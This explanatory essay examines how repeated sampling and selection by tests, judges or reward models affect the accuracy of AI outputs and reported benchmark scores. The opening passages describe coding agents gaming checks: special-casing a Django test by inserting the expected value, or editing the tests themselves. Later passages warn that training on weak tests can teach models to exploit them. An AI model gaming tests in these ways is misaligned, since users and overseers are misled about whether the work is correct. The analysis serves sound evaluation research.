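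An agent reads the error messages before it revises its code, so a revision isn't a fresh attempt. The messages usually help it find the real fault, but they can also reveal what the test checks for. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A test of the default permissions for uploaded files fails on the original code with a message that the value was 384 when it should have been 420. An agent could pass the test either by correcting the default everywhere or by inserting 420 only in the case that the test covers.

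Programmers call the second kind of patch special-casing. The estimate of ln k nats leaves out this effect of feedback. An agent that can edit the tests can pass even more simply by changing them.

### The arithmetic of fallible tests

Leave feedback aside and suppose that attempts are independent. A fraction c of them is correct, and every correct attempt passes the tests. A fraction f of the wrong attempts also passes. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is then

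c / (c + f(1−c)).

If c = 0.1 and f = 0.05, then out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are correct and pass, and 45 of the 900 wrong ones also pass. About 69% of the 145 accepted solutions are therefore correct. Resampling until something passes leaves the share at 69%, however many attempts it takes, because each accepted solution is a random draw from the same passing group.

More attempts do make it likelier that the user gets something. If the system stops at the first solution that passes, the outcomes are:

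| Maximum attempts | Correct solution | Wrong solution | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 32.1% | 14.4% | 53.4% |
| 8 | 49.3% | 22.2% | 28.6% |
| 20 | 66.0% | 29.7% | 4.4% |

Whether 20 attempts are better than one depends on how much harm a wrong solution does. In this example a correct solution is 2.2 times as likely as a wrong one. If an undetected bug does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a correct solution does good, every attempt makes the expected result worse, and the best number of attempts is zero. If it does less harm than that, every attempt improves the expected result, ignoring the cost of running it.

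Better tests and better models both raise the share. Cutting f from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the share from 69% to 92%. Keeping f at 0.05 but using a model that is right half the time raises it to 95%, so a test suite that is adequate for a strong model can be poor for a weak one.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict because their writers meant to check one particular change, not every valid solution. Rejecting correct solutions increases the number of attempts needed and, if the tests also accept some wrong solutions, lowers the share of accepted solutions that are correct. In the example, that share would fall to 53% if the tests rejected half of the correct solutions.

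### When tasks differ in difficulty

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), developed this arithmetic into a general argument against relying on repeated sampling. At the time, some researchers hoped that a cheap, weak model could match an expensive one by retrying until its code passed the tests.

The experiments used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has an extended version with many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check which of those were correct. They drew at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

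Weaker models had a smaller share of correct programs among those that passed, and the relationship was nearly linear. The formula predicts the direction of this result even if f is the same for every model, because a lower c gives a lower share. It also implies that if a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted attempts are, no number of samples will let the weak model catch up. Several of the models tested could not have matched GPT-4o by resampling. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, but such tasks were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

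Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty, and searched for the best number of attempts, ignoring the cost of computation. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

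The best number of attempts is finite because the set mixes easy and hard tasks. In the single-task arithmetic, more attempts either always help or never do. The paper's theoretical model uses figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model that is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the set, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs.

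On the first attempt, these figures give a 56% chance of an accepted correct program and an 11% chance of an accepted wrong one. If the tests reject that attempt, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and the second attempt has a 26% chance of producing an accepted correct program and a 19% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. By the third attempt the figures are 15% and 21%, so an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. This happens because most of the easy tasks already have an accepted program, not because the tests have become worse. The same thing happened when AlphaCode drew more samples across a set of problems.

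A patch is less trustworthy when it passed only after many failed attempts. This applies most clearly to independent retries. An agent that reads the error messages may be making real progress, so a long run of failures is weaker evidence against its final patch.

The experiments are a limited guide to current products because the tasks were single functions, people had written the tests, and the models are now old. For some models, the false-positive rate rose only slowly with more attempts, so the best number of attempts was much higher when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the models differed in this way. They also warn that models trained on feedback from weak tests may learn to exploit those tests. If so, the training that makes agents like Codex persist until tests pass could also raise f.

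### Code that passes tests and fails review

In real projects, a patch has to do more than pass tests. A contributor submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 patches by five models. The patches addressed real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, and 265 of the patches had passed its tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

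METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. This estimate allows for strict reviewing, as the reviewers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years before. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

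A program rejected for poor style isn't a false positive in the usual sense, because it may be correct. But these rejections matter for selection because the tests don't measure readability, so running more attempts against the same tests wouldn't select for it. Readability might correlate with correctness to some extent, since Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs that passed the tests followed style instructions less often than correct ones.

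METR's study may overstate the problem for current tools. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and most of that model's advantage over its predecessor was in code quality. The agents also couldn't revise their patches after review, whereas human contributors usually can. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

Acceptance rates on GitHub are harder to interpret. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes studies in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. It also covers a separate study in which most rejections of agents' requests came from reviewers abandoning the request, duplicate work, and failing builds or tests. A duplicate may be good code, so the rejection rate doesn't measure the share of wrong solutions.

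### How well models judge patches

If several candidate patches remain after testing, a model can choose among them or screen them. Model reviewers are already common. According to the Codex manual, Codex reviews every pull request at OpenAI. A reviewer helps only if it is more likely to accept a correct patch than a wrong one. If it is equally likely to accept either, the share of correct patches does not change, and using it to choose among eight patches is no better than taking the first.

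Some judges are no better than that. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that improves coding agents and their reviewers together. Of the code reviewers it used during one search, only the one with the highest benchmark score separated failing patches from passing ones. One reviewer was instructed to favor passing a patch when the evidence was balanced, which would reject fewer correct patches but let more wrong ones through.

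Agents also sometimes fail to pick out their successful attempts on tasks other than coding. *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which more attempts at general tasks raised the chance that at least one succeeded, but models choosing among their own attempts did not always choose a successful one.

A judge's errors compound over the rounds of a knockout tournament. With eight patches, the best one has to win three rounds, so if the judge picks the better of any two patches 80% of the time, the best patch wins the tournament only 51% of the time. A judge that makes random mistakes applies less selection pressure than the number of candidates suggests, which wastes computation but isn't dangerous in itself. A judge that is consistently biased toward confident explanations or long patches is more worrying, because adding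 candidates makes it more likely that one of them has the trait it favors.

### Better tests and human review

According to the formula, developers can get better results by improving the selector. Suppose tests accept 5% of wrong patches, as before, and a careful person then rejects 90% of those while accepting every correct patch. The combined f is 0.005. With up to 20 attempts, the user would get a correct patch 85% of the time and a wrong one 4% of the time, compared with 66% and 30% for tests alone. The reviewer would read fewer than three patches on average, because the tests would already have rejected most of the wrong ones.

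Some deployed systems stack their checks in this way. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent that fixes failing tests. Each patch must make the failing test pass, pass a check by a trained judge model, and pass the wider automated tests. The team that owns the failing test then reviews the patch as usual. The benefit of several stages depends on whether they catch different mistakes. If they all miss the same rare input, the chance of a bad patch getting through is higher than the product of their individual error rates.

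Models can also write better tests. The system in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* generates a test from the bug report and the patch, then runs it on the original code. If the test doesn't fail there, it can't show that the patch fixed anything, so the system doesn't use it to accept the patch. In the Django example, the test failed on the original code and passed on the patched code, and the system accepted the patch without asking a judge model. But the model that writes the test sees the patch, so if the patch sets the wrong value, the test may expect the same wrong value. That test would still fail on the original code and pass on the patched code.

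Human reviewers can also accept fixes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and measured 30 that maintainers had merged. Only 18 delivered the improvement, while nine had no significant effect or made performance worse. Of the 28 fixes that came with tests the study could check, 17 had tests that also passed on the unfixed code, so those tests gave reviewers no evidence that the fix worked. Performance is easy to misjudge by reading code, so reviewers may do better with ordinary bugs, but a measurement they could rerun would help them.

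Comparing several candidates can help a reviewer. If two patches behave differently on the same input, at least one may be wrong, and the reviewer knows where to look. According to Gomes, Cursor's parent agent can point out which models took the same approach and which did something unusual. AlphaCode also used agreement between candidates when it grouped programs by their outputs. Agreement is less informative when the candidates come from one model, because the model may have misread the request in the same way each time.

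## Benchmark scores that rest on many attempts

A benchmark score can come from a system that makes far more attempts at each problem than the product does. For example, a company may accurately report 93% on a mathematics exam when a single answer from its model is right 74% of the time. To understand what the higher score means for a customer, we need to know how many attempts the system made and how the testers chose among them.

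### The pass@k estimator

Pass@k can be measured by making k attempts at each problem and counting the problems with at least one success, but the result is noisy because each problem counts as either solved or unsolved, however close it was. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reduced this noise by drawing n = 200 samples for each HumanEval task, more than k, and counting the number c that passed the tests.

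Suppose we now pick k of the n samples at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, and C(n−c, k) of them include only failures. The chance that at least one picked sample is correct is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

which is then averaged over all the problems. If a model produces 10 samples and 2 are correct, there are 252 ways to pick 5 of them, and 56 of those contain no correct sample. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%.

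The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. The samples are independent, so any k of them are equivalent to k fresh attempts. If the model's true success rate is p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)ᵏ. The formula calculates the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain a success, so its expected value is exactly that probability.

Chen and colleagues warn that using the observed success rate, c/n, in place of p gives a biased estimate. In the example, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%. Suppose instead that a model succeeds half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%. With two samples per problem, the shortcut gives 0%, 75% or 100% for zero, one or two correct samples. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 62.5%. The counting estimator gives 0%, 100% or 100%, which average 75% with the same weights.

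### Perfect selectors and real ones

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result when an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best of k samples. They also wanted to know how well a system could do without an oracle. A tool that completes code as a programmer types usually has no tests to run, and it should offer only one suggestion.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports results for Codex-S, an early OpenAI model trained further on short, correct functions. With one sample per task, the model solved 37.7% of the tasks. With 100 samples per task, at least one sample was correct for 77.5% of the tasks. Selecting the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, which is 6.8 of the 39.8 percentage points of possible improvement, about a sixth.

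Pass@k is the highest score that any selector can reach by returning one of the k candidates. A consensus or best-of-n score already includes the selector's mistakes, so it measures a system that a company could sell if customers would pay for the samples. Pass@k does so only if the product can check answers as well as the testers can, for example with a proof checker.

The settings may differ too. Chen and colleagues found that a low temperature, which makes sampling less random, was best for a single attempt, while a higher one was best for 100 attempts because it made the samples more varied. One of their models got its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8, so no single setting would have produced both scores.

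### From o1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three scores for the reasoning model o1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students. With one sample per problem, o1 solved an average of 11.1 problems out of 15 (74%). Taking the consensus of 64 samples raised the average to 12.5 (83%), and reranking 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 13.9 (93%).

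If the reranking simply returned the top scorer, it applied up to 5.91 nats of selection pressure. OpenAI didn't describe the scoring function, so it may instead have combined the scores of samples with the same answer. Either way, using a learned score to select from 1,000 candidates still helped on this exam. The vote applied less pressure. No selector can exceed the best-of-n limit, which is 3.17 nats for 64 candidates, and a vote won by an answer with a 74% share applies only 0.3 nats.

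Consensus helped much less on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It raised o1's overall score from 77.3% to 78.0%, but lowered its biology score from 69.2% to 68.4%. One likely reason is that GPQA is multiple choice, so wrong attempts often give the same answer, whereas an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

OpenAI's charts showed a single sample as a solid bar and the vote as a shaded extension. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it used similar shading, and a review published the next day, Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, asked what the shaded regions meant. Without exact details, readers couldn't tell how much computation each model had used.

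The text of xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) does identify its headline score, 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, as a consensus of 64. The dispute was over the comparison with OpenAI's o3-mini. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures:

| Model | One attempt | Consensus of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
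| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | Not part of the comparison |

An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing its own consensus scores, which come from voting across many attempts, with a single-attempt score for o3-mini. With one attempt each, both Grok models scored lower than o3-mini. Voting also reversed the ranking of xAI's two models, because it raised the larger one's score by nearly twice as much.

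Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had used the same method. Data Phoenix found this defense not entirely accurate. OpenAI had compared one attempt by o3-mini with a consensus score for its older model o1, which favored the model it expected to do worse, while xAI's comparison favored its own new model. xAI also published the single-attempt scores, so a careful reader could make the fair comparison.

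Selection is measured here by the number of attempts, so one very long attempt counts as one candidate. Others in the dispute argued that equal numbers of attempts don't make a comparison fair, since the models may use different amounts of computation per attempt. This is a reasonable point about total computation, but it doesn't change the amount of selection.

Anthropic also published high-compute scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released that month. On some tests, the system drew 256 samples per question and used a scoring model to choose among them, which can apply up to 4.55 nats of selection pressure. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software issues, the system made several attempts at each issue and chose one patch to submit. Unlike xAI's vote, these methods could have favored answers that a scoring model overrated. A developer who bought access to only the model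 would have had to supply a scorer and pay for the extra samples.

### o3-preview and the released o3

The largest gap between a tested system and a product was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few grids of colored squares. In December 2024, OpenAI announced results for an early version of o3, now known as o3-preview, which drew 6 samples per task in a low-compute configuration and 1,024 in a high-compute one.

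The organization behind the puzzles later compared o3-preview with the models that OpenAI released in 2025. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* lists these results:

| System | Cost per task | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low compute | $200 | 75.7% |
| Released o3, high effort | $0.50 | 60.8% |
| Released o3-pro, high effort | $4.16 | 59.3% |

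The low-compute system cost 400 times as much per task as the released o3. Taking six samples explains at most a factor of six, and the remaining factor of about 67 must come from longer reasoning, a higher price per token or both. The system applied little selection pressure, at most 0.96 nats, so it was mainly an expensive model rather than an example of strong selection. The difference in scores doesn't measure the benefit of the six samples, because o3-preview and o3 were different models.

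Choosing among the 1,024 samples with a learned score could have applied up to 5.93 nats of selection pressure. However, ARC Prize cites o3-preview as an example of parallel sampling that ends in a vote. The winning answer in a vote usually stops changing within a few dozen samples, so most of the 1,024 would have used more compute while adding little pressure.

Paying more for a released model didn't close the gap. o3-pro cost about eight times as much as o3 and scored slightly lower, though the difference was small enough to be chance. ARC Prize concluded that developers should always report cost alongside accuracy, because they can raise accuracy by using more computation.

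### Launch pages and system cards

By 2026, the main scores on launch pages usually came from single attempts, at least where developers disclosed how many they used. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 88.0% of tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The results table uses the lower figure. It also lists a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, well above o3-preview's, and OpenAI doesn't mention repeated samples for that test.

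The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its attempts had been independent and all tasks equally hard, four attempts would have solved 96.2%. Sol therefore failed repeatedly on many of the same tasks, and on the 31.3% it never solved, even a perfect selector would have had no correct attempt to choose. Astra's failures fell much further, from 12.0% of tasks with one attempt to 0.8% with several.

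OpenAI reports each score in Astra's table as the maximum at any effort, so the best result might come from high effort on one test and medium on another. This selects among effort settings rather than among answers to a question, so it puts no selection pressure on any single answer. It can still make the model look slightly better than it is. If five effort settings were equally good and each measured score had an independent random error of about one point, the highest of the five would on average be 1.2 points too high. To match the reported scores, a customer would also have to know which setting was best for each kind of task.

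Safety tests have a better reason to use repeated attempts, since attackers can retry until an exploit works. Pass@k may therefore be a fair description of what they could achieve. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared the methods in developers' 2025 safety reports. Anthropic reported pass@30 for cybersecurity challenges and pass@5 for a test of virology knowledge. OpenAI reported pass@12 for cybersecurity challenges and a consensus of 32 for multiple-choice questions on biological risks.

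Pass@k results are hard to compare when k differs. If a model completes a challenge in 5% of independent attempts, its pass@12 is 46% and its pass@30 is 79%. Readers who saw only those two figures might think they belonged to very different models.

Many developers don't disclose enough for readers to correct for this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 sources for scores on seven benchmarks, including launch pages, system cards and leaderboards. Of these, 46% didn't give the number of submissions allowed per run, 56% didn't give the number of independent runs per task, and 69% didn't give a token limit. All the sources that gave a submission limit allowed only one submission per run.

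Running a task several times doesn't necessarily involve selection. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, requires five runs of each task, and averaging them makes a score more precise without making it higher. A launch page that mentions only that there were five attempts omits the more important detail of whether the developer averaged them or kept the best.

### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

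McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also ran the most thorough test of how much repeated attempts contribute to current scores. The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model worked on five benchmarks with the same simple agent software. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro test software tasks, FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, the hard part of HealthBench tests medical advice, and Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge in many fields.

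Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, often far above the usual limit. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, a summary replaced its earlier steps. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, the feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the other, the feedback showed whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Each model made five runs per task in each condition.

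The cap of 999 hardly mattered, because almost every run ended when the model succeeded, used up its tokens or submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On all the benchmarks except Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, models got 90% of the gain from repeated submissions within three or four answers.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tokens per run | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | One long run | Ten shorter runs, same total tokens |
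|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 10 million | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 30 million | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 10 million | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| HealthBench (hard) | 100 | 10 million | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 5 million | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |

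Feedback clearly raised the final success rate only on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, resubmitting helped almost three times as much when models learned whether they were right, which shows how much a score can depend on an oracle. A customer who asks an expert-level question usually can't provide that information, although a programmer with a good test suite can provide something close to it.

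Even the gains without feedback assume a perfect selector, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. When they scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The rate did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct answer once they had it. A small pilot suggested that a model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

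The last two columns compare the pass@1 of one long run with the pass@10 of ten independent runs that share the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped a lot on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where models answer without tools. It helped much less on the other three benchmarks, where models need many steps to make progress. On FrontierMath, which had only 12 tasks, the difference is a third of a task. The ten runs overtook the single run at about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only near the full budget on the others.

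Grading errors may account for some of the large gain on HealthBench. A small model graded the answers, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger judges had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Even symmetric errors can raise pass@10, because it counts a task as solved if any of ten runs scores above a threshold. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors are symmetric and cancel out over many answers, but this applies only to averages. An answer whose true score was 0.2 below the threshold would pass about 20% of the time if the errors were normally distributed, and at least one of ten such answers would pass about 89% of the time if the errors were also independent. The real errors clustered by question, which would make the effect smaller. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judge wrongly accepted only about 0.05% of incorrect answers,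 far too few to explain the gain there.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from parallel runs, but six models are too few to firmly establish a trend. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. These results are consistent with the modest gain that GPT-5.6's ultra setting gave on Terminal-Bench.

Longer runs raised scores more on some tests than on others. Raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, and raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam. Exceeding the usual token limits added 1.3 points or less on the other three tests. The study also drew on earlier cybersecurity tests of ten models on 71 challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten models were still improving at that limit. Five models also attempted The Last Ones, a simulated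 attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens, and three of them were still improving at that limit. A safety test with a small token budget could therefore miss abilities that an attacker with a larger budget would find, even in a single attempt.

### What a paying user receives

A headline benchmark score can exceed a product's performance because of selection, a different model, or both. OpenAI's 93% on AIME for o1 is the clearest example. At launch, ChatGPT users got o1-preview instead of o1, and it solved 44.6% of the problems with one sample. Selection accounts for 19 points of the 48-point gap, and the difference between the models accounts for almost 30.

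The table gives the limit on selection pressure for the headline result. Its last column gives the published score that comes closest to measuring what customers could use.

| Headline result | Attempts and selector | Limit on pressure | Nearest score for a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 on AIME 2024, 93% | 1,000, learned score | 5.91 nats | 44.6% (o1-preview) |
| Grok 3 on AIME 2025, 93.3% | 64, vote | 3.17 nats | 77.3%, if Think mode makes one attempt |
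| o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1, 75.7% | 6, probably a vote | 0.96 nats | 60.8% (released o3) |
| GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, 99.2% | 4, perfect selector | 0.64 nats | 88.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, 88.0% | 1, none | 0 nats | 88.0% |

xAI told Grok 3 customers to press the Think button to use the model's reasoning, but didn't say whether the button started one attempt or several. If it started one, customers got answers with no selection and about 3.4 times as many errors as the headline score implied.

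Astra's main score involves no selection among attempts, so it doesn't overstate the selection an ordinary customer receives. The customer may still get worse results on such tasks, because OpenAI tested its models in a research environment and the released version refuses some advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Astra Pro, for which it lists no separate scores. If Pro chooses among parallel attempts, its buyers receive more selection than the published scores reflect and may get better results.

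## At what strength selection by a learned score starts to fail

OpenAI's o1 got its best AIME result by reranking 1,000 answers with a learned score. In other experiments, selecting by a learned score made answers worse with only a few hundred candidates. The number of candidates at which selection starts to fail depends so heavily on the scorer's errors that no single number is safe for every system.

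### How selection favors errors

Adding candidates keeps improving the selected answer when quality and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed. But if very large errors are more common than very high quality, the top-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be one the scorer overrated. Its true quality then falls back toward that of a single sample, or below it if the most overrated answers are also worse than average.

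Suppose that answer quality and the scorer's ordinary errors are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, but one answer in 1,000 is an exploit that the scorer ranks above everything else. Suppose also that the exploit's quality is 5 standard deviations below that of the average ordinary answer.

| Candidates | Expected quality if no exploit appears | Chance that an exploit appears and wins | Expected quality overall |
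|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.4% | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.15 |
| 32 | 1.46 | 3.2% | 1.26 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 6.2% | 1.24 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 22.6% | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63.2% | −2.32 |

Quality peaks at around 40 candidates, or 2.7 nats. The winner's score keeps rising after that, so a developer who tracked only the score would not notice the decline in quality. If exploits were ten times rarer, the peak would move to around 300 candidates, and a test that stopped at 100 would show only improvement.

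### Early measurements

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that most later experiments also use. They trained a verifier to predict whether a written solution was correct and returned the solution it rated highest. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400, or 5.0 nats, and then fell because larger pools contained more wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

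Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect systematically the next year. They treated a large reward model as the true measure of quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. For best-of-n, the gain in true quality followed the curve

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence.

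This curve is very flat near its peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes at 4 nats, or about 150 candidates. With 1,000 candidates the gain is still 95% of its maximum, and it doesn't fall to zero until about 24 million. A developer whose scorer follows this curve can therefore use several times as many candidates as the peak and lose little. The gain falls much faster in the exploit example, because a single type of error comes to fill the top of the ranking.

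In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem for *Large Language Monkeys*. Pass@k kept rising, but accuracy with majority voting and reward models leveled off after a few hundred samples. Most of the samples were therefore wasted, but accuracy didn't fall, so the plateau isn't a Goodhart effect.

### Right answers against wrong ones

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) reused Brown's samples to work out when best-of-n improves and when it fails. They treat the outcome as a competition between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

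With two candidates, the scorer makes a difference only if one is right and the other wrong. Suppose that a fraction p of samples is right, and that the scorer ranks a right answer above a wrong one with probability q. Going from one candidate to two then changes the chance of returning a right answer by

p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

The second candidate helps if q is above one half and hurts if it is below.

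With many candidates, only the top scores in each group matter. If scores are normally distributed, the highest right score is about μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n), where μ_c is the mean score of right answers and σ_c is their standard deviation. The highest wrong score follows the same formula with μ_w and σ_w. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong ones have the larger spread, accuracy rises at first and later falls toward zero. The top wrong score catches up at about

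n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale at which the two maxima cross, which may not be exactly the best number of candidates. In simulations with normal scores, n* matched the peak well.

The exponential makes n* extremely sensitive to the scores. On GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model gave right answers an average score of 6.4 and wrong ones 2.5, with variances of 2.2 and 7.5. With these figures, the formula puts n* at about 120 candidates. For Llama's answers to MATH, a set of competition problems, n* is roughly 25,000. For MATH answers from an older model, Pythia-12B, the two variances are nearly equal, and n* is far more candidates than any computer could sample.

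The real data covered 2,878 pairs, each made up of a math or programming problem and a model that answered it. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each pair and simulated best-of-n 1,000 times at each n. The table gives the accuracy for four reward models, over all problems and over those where the researchers found overoptimization.

| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Affected problems, highest accuracy | Affected problems, n = 8,192 |
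|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 16.3% (n = 256) | 3.7% |
| Skywork 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 26.1% (n = 512) | 17.9% |
| Skywork 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 16.2% (n = 256) | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% (n = 32) | 5.7% |

Across all problems, accuracy rose with every doubling of n for all four reward models. But even the best of the four added only 6 points with 256 times as many samples.

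The large losses on the affected problems should be discounted somewhat. Yano and colleagues chose these problems because selection had failed on them, so the average was bound to fall. The simulation method may also explain part of the final drop. When a simulation draws 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000, it selects the pool's top-scoring answer more than half the time, so the result for each problem depends heavily on whether that one answer is correct. At 1,024 candidates, accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.7 points below its peak.

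Right answers had the higher mean score on 89% of problems. On 71% of problems, wrong answers also had the larger spread, so under the normal approximation accuracy on those problems should eventually fall as more answers are sampled. Overall average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples, so either many of these declines start beyond that point or the approximation fails. The scores were often not normally distributed, and for several of the reward models, fewer than half of the score distributions passed a normality test.

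On the other 11% of problems, wrong answers had a higher mean score than correct ones. If scores are normally distributed, adding even a second candidate lowers accuracy on these problems. The overall average doesn't show this loss because selection helps on most of the others.

### Losses with a small reward model

The clearest losses on whole benchmarks come from OASST, an open reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. *From Curiosity to Caution* tested it on sets of 1 to 512 candidate answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On MATH-500, a harder mathematics benchmark, accuracy fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. The largest drop, from 17.3% to 1.7%, was on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

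The reward model ranked a wrong answer to one word problem first out of 1,000 responses, apparently because it was long and looked methodical. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct difference between Raymond and David is 100 pounds. The response had numbered steps but used half of David's laundry instead of half of Sarah's, which gave 50. On another problem, the reward model ranked a short, correct solution 976th.

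OASST's age only partly explains its loss of accuracy. Two newer Skywork reward models, with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, also lost accuracy on GSM8K at large n and performed worse than OASST overall.

Huang and colleagues ran a broader comparison with 8,192 candidates. They combined four reward models with four small language models on GSM8K, MATH, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did not test one of the language models on MATH, which left 11 pairs of model and task. With the OASST reward model, best-of-n did worse than a single sample in 9 of the 11. On GSM8K, all four language models lost between 3% and 12% of their starting accuracy.

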